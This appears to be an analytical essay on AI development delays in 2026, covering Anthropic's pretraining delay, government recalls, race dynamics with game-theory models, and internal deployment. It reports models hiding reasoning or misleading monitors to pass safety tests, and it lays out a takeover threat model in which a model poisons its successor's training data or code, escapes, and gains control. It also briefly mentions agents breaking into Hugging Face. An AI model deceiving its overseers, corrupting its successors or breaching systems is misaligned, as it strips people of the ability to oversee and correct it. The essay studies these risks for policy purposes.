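The six-week delay applies only to pretraining a model that Anthropic hasn't trained yet, not to its hold on releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, conflated the two, so his readers may have expected a finished model in January. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, distinguishes them. Smaller research projects continue during the pretraining delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved, and says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as Mathur reports.

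It is less clear which models the hold on general release covers. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and had pushed back some launches. Scripps News noted that the company had nevertheless continued to release new models, and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* interpreted the hold as covering only some frontier models. Anthropic had put Fable 5.2 on general release three weeks before the essay. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said that Fable's safeguards allowed the company to offer the model to all users.

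Either the hold began after 9 November, or it never applied to models at Fable 5.2's level. The second is more likely, because Amodei said the classifiers fell short of the standard for "more capable models", and Anthropic had just judged them adequate for Fable 5.2. The hold therefore probably covers only unreleased models stronger than Fable 5.2. Anthropic doesn't appear to have named them. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic has an internal "Model 4", distinct from the model behind Mythos 5.2, but nobody has confirmed that Model 4 is on hold.

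On this reading, the hold costs Anthropic future sales but no current ones. Tech Trenches remarks unkindly that everything the company had to sell that quarter arrived on schedule. A long hold may still be expensive, since customers mostly buy new models. Anthropic had accepted a longer delay earlier in the year, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public.

### Delays at the government's request or order

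The US government held up two models in the summer of 2026, and in neither case did it use a law about AI safety.

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through export controls, which limit who may receive a technology. Officials cited national security concerns without defining them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19. The public had already had Fable 5 for three days, so this was more a recall than a delayed release.

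The government said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, thought a fix was impossible, because a model that is good at writing secure code must also be good at recognising insecure code. He expected that Anthropic could comply only by no longer blocking such requests or by making Fable worse at programming in general. Fable 5's new classifier interrupts ordinary coding work more often, which is a milder version of his second prediction.

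Anthropic objected that no developer can stop every jailbreak, so a standard of recalling a model over a single narrow one would halt nearly all new releases. The company was defending its own product, but the objection matters for any rule that a model must wait until its safeguards are ready. A model would never be released if its safeguards had to be perfect, so a workable standard has to specify which requests they must block and how much effort an attacker should need to get past them.

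OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 in a limited preview for 13 days at the White House's request, without a legal order. Because OpenAI complied voluntarily, nobody had to establish whether the government could have compelled it. Neither case appears to have followed a published threshold, so another developer would struggle to predict from them when its own model might be stopped, or for how long.

### Whether outsiders can check a delay

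Companies impose most delays on themselves. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders never see the dates, and that applies to the end of a delay as much as to its start, because Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. A hold on general release is easier to observe, because anyone can see that a model isn't on sale. But a company that lacked the computing power to serve a new model, for instance, could call the delay a safety measure.

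There is some independent evidence that the pretraining delay was real. In its S-1, filed on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, Anthropic told investors that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Even Tech Trenches accepts that something changed. Anthropic also had reason not to invent a delay, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk and a delay is bad news for investors.

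Anthropic's share price is less useful for judging whether the delay was a sacrifice. The shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, according to WPXI, so the essay doesn't seem to have frightened investors. But index funds had to buy the shares regardless of the essay, because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes that day.

A visit by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows both what outsiders can learn about a company and what the company can keep from the public. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). This gave an outside measure of the pace of development, which Anthropic had an interest in presenting favourably. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found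 most informative. In September, Amodei had conceded a similar limit to the company's own reports, admitting that Anthropic is still "choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

The objection is stronger when applied to how a delay ends. In June 2026 Anthropic said that a meaningful pause among developers would need rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who oversees it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Anthropic's own hold on general release has a trigger and is meant to end when its misuse classifiers are better, but Amodei didn't say what test score would be enough or name an outside body to confirm the improvement.

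Another weakness of the 14-day wait is that Anthropic exempts safety and security research. A tool that finds errors in training code could help researchers both correct a model's behaviour and build a stronger model. Anthropic decides whether such work is exempt, and Tech Trenches notes that the company hasn't promised to publish a record of how it uses the model during those two weeks.

Even an honest company may not know when a model is ready. In November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. One researcher said that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Such a model could pass a safety test because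 it has learned to look safe. Some employees concluded that the companies should stop training new models, since waiting longer helps only if the safety tests can be trusted.

### Embedded evaluators and a legal waiting period

Amodei's main remedy for the problem of verification is embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company with desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same access as its own risk staff. METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture have taken on this role at Anthropic. Such evaluators could answer much of Tech Trenches' objection by checking computing records to see when a pretraining run started and whether anyone had used a new model in capability research during its first 14 days.

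Mowshowitz praises the commitment but says companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that audits will be too weak, because an evaluator who finds that a company has broken its own rule can report it but can't stop the model's release.

Amodei wants legislation that would let regulators block a frontier model's training, internal use or general release if its safeguards didn't match its capabilities. A government agency, or outside testers it licenses, would test the models. The proposal would in effect turn the companies' thresholds into law. He is also open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but he prefers blocking models because a company can then earn permission to proceed by making its technology safer.

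A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted to Congress a few weeks earlier was much narrower. As Tech Trenches describes it, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model, and it would have had to show an imminent danger that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Imminent harm is hard to show for a model that nobody outside the company has used, so the draft would probably have held back few models before release.

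The other remedy is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a substantially more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before it influences its successor. The company could still release the model to the public on the first day.

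Such a rule slows development more when the new model is more useful for research. Suppose the new model would make capability research *r* times as fast as the previous one did, and the law imposes a wait of *d* days. During the wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken *d* / *r* days with the new one, so the schedule slips by *d* × (1 − 1/*r*) days.

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
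|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day lost | 5 days lost | 8 days lost |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

METR's estimate of a doubling covers a year and several models, so the gain from a single new model is probably smaller. Anthropic's 14-day experiment is therefore likely to set its research back by less than a week per model, although the company says it may lengthen the wait. A 90-day rule would cause a longer delay, and its effect would grow as AI became better at AI research. If a model could design its successor in an afternoon, almost all the time between models would be spent waiting. A company could then complete at most about four rounds of self-improvement a year, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait.

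## The case that delay hands the lead to rivals

A company that holds a model back for 90 days while its competitors carry on can lose up to 90 days of its lead. Some people in the industry think a careful company should not accept this loss, because whoever overtakes it will probably care less about safety. Governments make a similar argument about rival states, and in US debates the rival is usually China. In both versions, the world gets a dangerous capability at about the same time whatever the careful party does, so delay mainly changes who has it first.

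### What a careful company loses by waiting

Customers who want the strongest model will buy it from whoever sells it. A company that loses them has less money for computing power and for its next model. It may also lose staff, since many researchers want to work on the best systems. It may lose influence too, since legislators and other developers listen more to a company at the frontier.

Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the field's pace and the careful ones could no longer do their safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Even short delays seem to matter to the companies. Business Today reports that Amodei called six weeks a significant delay given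 the fierce competition among US developers.

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". By this he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For instance, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The strategy works best for the leading company, though he thinks a company further back can still use it.

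He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". A company that releases early to keep its influence gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and it may then have to release its next model even earlier. The commercial argument also depends on the rival being less careful, and every company can believe that about the others. A lost lead is not always permanent either, because if customers switch easily, a company that is three months late with a better model can win many of them back.

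### The race between countries

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the national version as the view that a government, usually the US government, should make reaching AGI before anyone else its main aim in AI development. A country that accepts this view avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors'. The view assumes that another country is racing or soon will be. The paper argues that racing faces severe challenges even if one accepts much of its supporters' worldview. Amodei objects to a full stop partly out of a similar fear, since he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

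In a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, the US defence department, now called the Department of War (2026), told its senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and it made this a primary criterion for buying them. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. New contracts for AI services must also allow "any lawful use", which would stop suppliers from adding their own restrictions on lawful military work. The department announced the strategy publicly in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*.

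Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by reliability or performance. The objection is slightly unfair, because the memorandum also orders measures of "mission impact". But the memorandum doesn't estimate either of the risks it compares, so its central claim is unsupported.

The memorandum concerns how fast the armed forces adopt models, not when companies release them. But the 30 days start at public release, so a company that delays general release also delays the military unless they agree on earlier access. Even so, the national argument only weakly supports general release. A government can use a model under limited release, whereas general release also gives access to people in the rival country, who may distil the model into one of their own. Someone who worries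 mainly about China could reasonably want the strongest models kept off the market. The US government acted on a similar worry five months after the memorandum, when it barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies have each finished a model. Each must decide whether to release it now or wait for better safeguards, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers below rate each outcome for each company, counting everything it cares about, including profit and safety. Higher numbers are better.

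| | Company B waits | Company B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Company A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. A does better by releasing in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore release and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless, and better information about the other's intentions wouldn't prevent it.

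Now suppose that customers avoid a company that releases alone, or that the law fines it, so that its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5. If B waits, A now prefers to wait too, because 3 is more than 2.5. But if B releases, A still prefers to release. Both waiting and both releasing are therefore stable outcomes. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, waiting gives A an average of 1 + 2*p* and releasing gives it 2 + 0.5*p*, so waiting is better only if *p* is above two thirds. The penalty makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Customers could also reward a company that waits alone, and if this raised its payoff from 1 to more than 2, waiting would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

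Companies also release many models, so they play the game repeatedly. Under the original payoffs, suppose each company waits until the other releases, then releases in every later round. A company that releases first gains 1 point in that round and loses 1 point in every later round. It does at least as well by waiting if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. This reasoning fails if a company thinks one release could settle the race for good, because there might then be no later rounds in which to lose points.

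At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. If both men meant it, their companies are playing the second game and lack confidence in each other. But these statements don't commit either company to anything, and a company in the first game would have the same reason to make them.

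*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a large danger won't stop the race, because in its model the players race however large the shared catastrophe is. To see how this can happen, suppose a release has probability *p* of causing a disaster in which each company suffers a loss of *D*. If the rival is about to release anyway, a company's expected loss is *p* × *D* whether it releases or waits, so *D* doesn't affect its decision. The reasoning fails if the company's own release adds a separate risk *q*, because releasing then raises its expected loss by (1 − *p*) × *q* × *D*, and the size of the disaster matters again. How close *q* is to zero depends on how easily someone who wants to do harm could use the rival's model instead.

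### More competitors and more information

The two-company game leaves out how many companies are racing and what they know about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies both in a model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. Armstrong and his co-authors call *e* enmity. It runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

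Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the races the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. If it is less than 1, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, because each team is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by taking risks.

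The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this example, the race is more dangerous when teams know everyone's capability, because the leader then cuts its precautions if the second team is close behind.

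Both effects have exceptions. If skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race slightly safer. With *μ* at 4 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Publishing every team's capability can also help when skill and enmity both matter little. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 0.5, it lowers the chance of disaster from 78% to 67%.

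A later model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that companies compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to win when they learn they are close. The leading US developers are probably in the second, more dangerous position. Amodei estimates that they are at most a few months apart, and public tests show each developer roughly where the others stand.

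All these results depend on the assumption that the first team wins everything, which is rarely true of a product launch. A company that comes second with a chatbot can still earn billions. The models are most relevant to release dates if one launch could give a company a lasting advantage, and they fit the race to build self-improving AI better than competition for sales.

Companies can also learn whether a rival has stopped, and this helps more. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop a technology until each decides, irreversibly, to stop. Progress raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's, but it also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the proportional gain in profit from a little more development, with the rival standing still, no longer exceeds the risk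 of disaster. For example, a firm continues if another month would raise its profits by 3% at a 1% risk of disaster, but not if the risk is also 3%. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too.

If news of a stop travels slowly enough, the model also has equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If it travels faster, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they go too far by an amount that depends on the average delay in detecting a stop. If trust is so low that a firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, both an immediate stop and a race to disaster are possible. Better monitoring can then make things worse before it makes them better, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

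In this model, the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so a hold on general release would not reduce the danger, even though rivals can see the hold immediately. Rivals would need to see a halt in training, which embedded evaluators could confirm.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI both account for competitors in their safety frameworks. GovAI explains that until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This applied whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

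The difference between what Anthropic recommends for every developer and what it promises to do itself is greatest for AI that could fully automate the work of top research teams, or speed it up dramatically. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong case that even users backed by a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe with it or with stolen weights. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests and published risk reports with outside review, but it doesn't promise to meet the standard it recommends.

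Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments that take effect only if rivals act too. Anthropic will try to stay in line with the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had pushed for the change, plays down how much the policy changed. Anthropic had always been able to revise it, and earlier versions said that the company might drop key commitments if other developers had no similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was nevertheless responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". If so, the old promise was weaker than it looked, but a company that has made a promise still has to explain itself if it wants to break it.

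OpenAI's rule starts from the opposite default. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

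These conditions limit a race to the bottom. Two companies that followed the rule couldn't undercut each other, because each would have to remain more protective than the other. But a third company outside the rule could still lead both to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level. The condition about overall risk covers only severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an adjustment could increase smaller harms and still pass. OpenAI's leadership can also overrule the internal safety group that advises it on safeguards.

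The two defaults matter most when a company can't tell what its rivals are doing. Under OpenAI's rule, the company keeps its stricter requirements until it has evidence that a rival has been careless, whereas under Anthropic's it keeps to its own plan until it has evidence that its rivals are careful. Companies can usually see a careless release, but they can rarely confirm what safeguards a rival uses internally. OpenAI's rule, as written, is therefore better designed for caution.

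### How rivals responded to ChatGPT

People who argue for speed assume that rivals will go ahead whatever a careful company does, while those who argue for restraint often assume that rivals will respond to its example. The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the best-known case of one company's release changing another's plans.

When ChatGPT appeared, Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had announced in May 2021 but opened only to small groups of testers. Three weeks later, Grant and Metz (2022) reported in the New York Times article *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* that Google's management had declared an emergency and moved teams to work on AI products. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and let the public start using it on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch.

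This is good evidence that ChatGPT brought Google's release forward. Google already had the model but had chosen to be cautious, and journalists reported at the time that it changed course because of ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT accelerated the underlying research, since Google had been building language models for years. Google would probably also have released a chatbot eventually, because it had begun public tests before ChatGPT existed. Microsoft added to the pressure by preparing to put OpenAI's technology into its own search engine, a plan it announced the day after Google announced Bard.

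If OpenAI had waited until March 2023 and launched its chatbot with GPT-4, Google would probably have reacted a few months later than it did. The public and legislators would also have noticed the technology later, so the delay would have postponed both the race and the response to it.

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began selling access in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

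By holding back its chatbot, Anthropic may have delayed by some months the rush that followed ChatGPT, but a chatbot from a little-known company might have attracted far less attention than OpenAI's did. Anthropic's decision didn't stop OpenAI from launching ChatGPT. It also isn't a fair test of whether rivals reciprocate, because Anthropic explained the decision publicly only after ChatGPT was out, so rivals had no public example to follow before then.

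OpenAI considered the same problem before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) defined "acceleration risk" as the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI cited this as one reason it had spent eight months on safety work before the launch. It also recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes to the launch would affect the race. They predicted that a quieter publicity campaign would reduce acceleration, and so would waiting another six months, which OpenAI did not do.

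The forecasts show that OpenAI knew its timing could affect its rivals and had been advised that delay would help. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had waited, and OpenAI called its forecasting method experimental. It also noted that keeping publicity quiet has less effect when a new capability is easy for people to try. ChatGPT, for example, had spread a few months earlier even though OpenAI launched it as a modest "research preview."

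### What withholding Mythos cost Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic gave up more by waiting. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), it had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Until then, it gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. In October, Amodei included this among nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

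Amodei was defending Anthropic against Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that had criticised Anthropic's draft safety bill, so he had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice, and he gave no figure for it in dollars or customers. The lead was still plausibly valuable. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos solved 77.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, compared with 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*.

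R&D World argues that a shortage of computing power, as well as safety, probably shaped the decision to delay Mythos. Three days before announcing the model, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use Claude through certain outside agent tools. Its chat service had been available only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, with about 27 hours of disruption. If Anthropic couldn't have served Mythos to the public in April, the safety decision cost it less than four months of sales.

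The delay also reduced Anthropic's lead in the market, but not necessarily its lead in development, because its staff could work with the model while outsiders waited. In the two-company game, a waiting company's payoff falls from 3 to 1 when its rival releases. Anthropic's loss was probably smaller because it kept some of the model's benefits to itself.

### Whether rivals followed Anthropic's example

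Meta released a new frontier model, Muse Spark, on 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos. The timing is weak evidence that rivals exploit restraint, because Meta can't have prepared a launch overnight. Muse Spark also ranked only fourth on a composite index of publicly available models, so Meta had no model as strong as Mythos to hold back. Its launch shows that Anthropic's decision didn't stop ordinary releases, but nobody had reason to expect that it would.

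GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, is a stronger case for the pessimists. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Its developers had evidently kept working while Anthropic waited, but they would presumably have done so whenever Anthropic released. An earlier release might even have helped them by letting them learn from Mythos sooner.

OpenAI also held models back in 2026, but each time for a more direct reason than Anthropic's example. It limited GPT-5.6 because the White House asked, staged the release of Astra after the model reached a threshold in OpenAI's framework, and postponed GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed internal tests. Anthropic's delay may have made these decisions easier to defend to investors and customers, but no public evidence shows that it caused them.

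Rivals have been more willing to match Anthropic's promises. After Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The White House later advocated similar steps for the whole industry, according to Amodei. OpenAI's pledge is the best recent evidence for a race to the top, because it explicitly answered Anthropic's. But OpenAI was also under pressure after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it might have accepted outside evaluators without Anthropic's example.

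OpenAI didn't match the delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November. Later that day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI had already paused its own training in September. Admitting an evaluator barely reduces a company's lead, so OpenAI's willingness to match the promise to admit one is little evidence of whether it would match a delay of several months.

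## The case against delaying release while development continues

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public while its staff kept using it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 blog post from AI Futures Notes, argues that this arrangement is dangerous. It tentatively advises against delaying a model's general release unless the company also slows development and internal deployment. The post is mainly about the risk that a misaligned AI takes control of the world, or that a small group does so with an AI that serves only them.

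### A model that builds its successor

The author reduces a takeover to two repeating steps. First, a company uses a model in its own AI research to help build a more capable one. Then it releases the new model to the public. If the new model is able and inclined to take over, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it for AI research and the cycle repeats.

The author thinks safety checks at public release come too late, even though the catastrophe in this account follows one, because the model that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists ways this could happen. For instance, a model could poison the training data it writes for its successor or corrupt the training code. The paper warns that such damage may be hard to detect and could compound over time. A model that secretly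 served a few executives could pass on its loyalty in the same way.

The post takes its example from the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. A model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, years after people lost the ability to stop it.

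A company could in theory refuse to release such a model. The author concedes that a model needs more capability to take over from inside a company than after general release, but doubts that a refusal would last. The model might convincingly appear safe or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. Competitors would pressure the company to sell something so useful. The model might also escape, or thieves might copy it.

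If this reasoning is right, checks at release do little against misalignment that began earlier. But delaying release makes the danger worse only if outsiders could do something useful with earlier access. A model that can fool its makers could probably fool its customers too, and customers can't see what it did to the company's training code.

### How delay widens the gap

*When to Release an AI Model* argues that delaying release widens the capability gap between the models a company's staff can use and those the public can use. Suppose a company keeps finishing slightly better models, and their capability grows by *g* points a month. If staff get each model *I* months after training and the public gets it *R* months after, the gap is *g* × (*R* − *I*) points.

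| Growth per month | Wait for staff | Wait for the public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | None | 3 months | 6 points |
| 4 points | None | 3 months | 12 points |
| 2 points | 1 month | 3 months | 4 points |
| 2 points | 3 months | 3 months | None |

The company can narrow the gap by releasing sooner, making its own staff wait or slowing development. One commenter read the post's subtitle, "Unless you also delay development and internal deployment", as a recommendation to do the last two. Anthropic's 14-day wait adds about half a month to *I*, but only for research that would make later models more capable. For models that can automate most AI research, the post's author would prefer companies to release each model before using it for their own research, so that the public is briefly ahead of them.

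Under many assumptions, Bostrom (2026) instead favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This pause could widen the gap, depending on what the company does with the model in the meantime.

Past delays have varied. According to Delaney and his co-authors, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before release, though OpenAI may have tested it for longer. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 42 days before its announcement and 105 days before the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class. These figures show no steady trend. When capability grows fast, even a short delay can leave a wide gap between internal and public models. If Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, the same delay leaves about twice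 the gap. The gap could also widen if companies keep their best research models to themselves, as Delaney and his co-authors think they may.

The author thinks a wide gap between internal and public models is harmful because it gives society less time to understand what AI can do and leaves a few companies with capabilities that nobody else has. Outside safety researchers also have to study weaker models, and the public goes without tools that could help people reason and coordinate. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that illustrates this claim but isn't evidence for it, only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, and this contributes to the failure to act.

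Releasing every model on the day it was finished wouldn't completely close the gap between the public and a developer's staff, who could still do much more with a similar model. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards that make public models refuse requests. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* adds that internal models may be able to read a company's private code and start training runs, which customers' models can't do.

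### What the author concedes

The author accepts that delay probably reduces misuse over the following weeks and months. Over roughly one to five years the effect is less clear, because release lets people learn about risks by using models and lets more defenders prepare. In the longer run, the author thinks delay is probably harmful, since the worst weapons may be ones that future superintelligent systems invent, and the outcome would then depend on how well society had handled the arrival of AI in general.

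The balance also depends on the type of danger. Defending against a biological weapon is probably harder than defending against a cyberattack, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting defenders much, whereas cybersecurity defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. The author rates the catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models as quite low and tentatively believes Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training. The post offers no measurements to support that rating. Anthropic had tested the model and thought its ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws made it too dangerous for general release.

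Early release may also speed up AI research elsewhere. The author calls this plausibly the biggest drawback, because rivals can use a public model for their own research or distil it. They then reach dangerous capabilities sooner, which leaves the leading company less time to spend on safety. The author guesses that the benefits are larger, but much of the argument depends on this guess. If more companies rushed to automate their research, a misaligned model would have more chances to build its successor, which is the danger early release is supposed to reduce.

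A company could block public users from doing frontier AI research with its model, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. That would help with rivals, but it would leave the gap between the company and the public widest in AI research, where the author thinks it matters most. It might also hinder outside safety researchers, whose work can look much like frontier AI research.

Finally, the author concedes that delaying release may lead companies to delay internal use as well. This fits events at Anthropic, which withheld Mythos in the spring and by November was limiting its staff's use of a frontier model. Lotz reports that Amodei called the November measures proactive and said no security incident had prompted them. But he had cited the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier as a reason to slow down, so the release delay may have contributed little to the November limits.

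### Earlier work on internal deployment

AI Futures Notes acknowledges earlier work by METR, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Researchers in this field had already warned that a misaligned model could corrupt a company's research and that a few people could gain power unnoticed. They mostly called for more oversight of internal use rather than earlier release.

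METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticised safety frameworks for concentrating on tests before public release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful model can endanger the public before it leaves the company, because thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it or it may pursue goals of its own. METR recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wanted companies to forecast their next models' capabilities, secure the weights, monitor internal use, tell the public how they manage these risks and protect whistleblowers. It still considered testing before release necessary.

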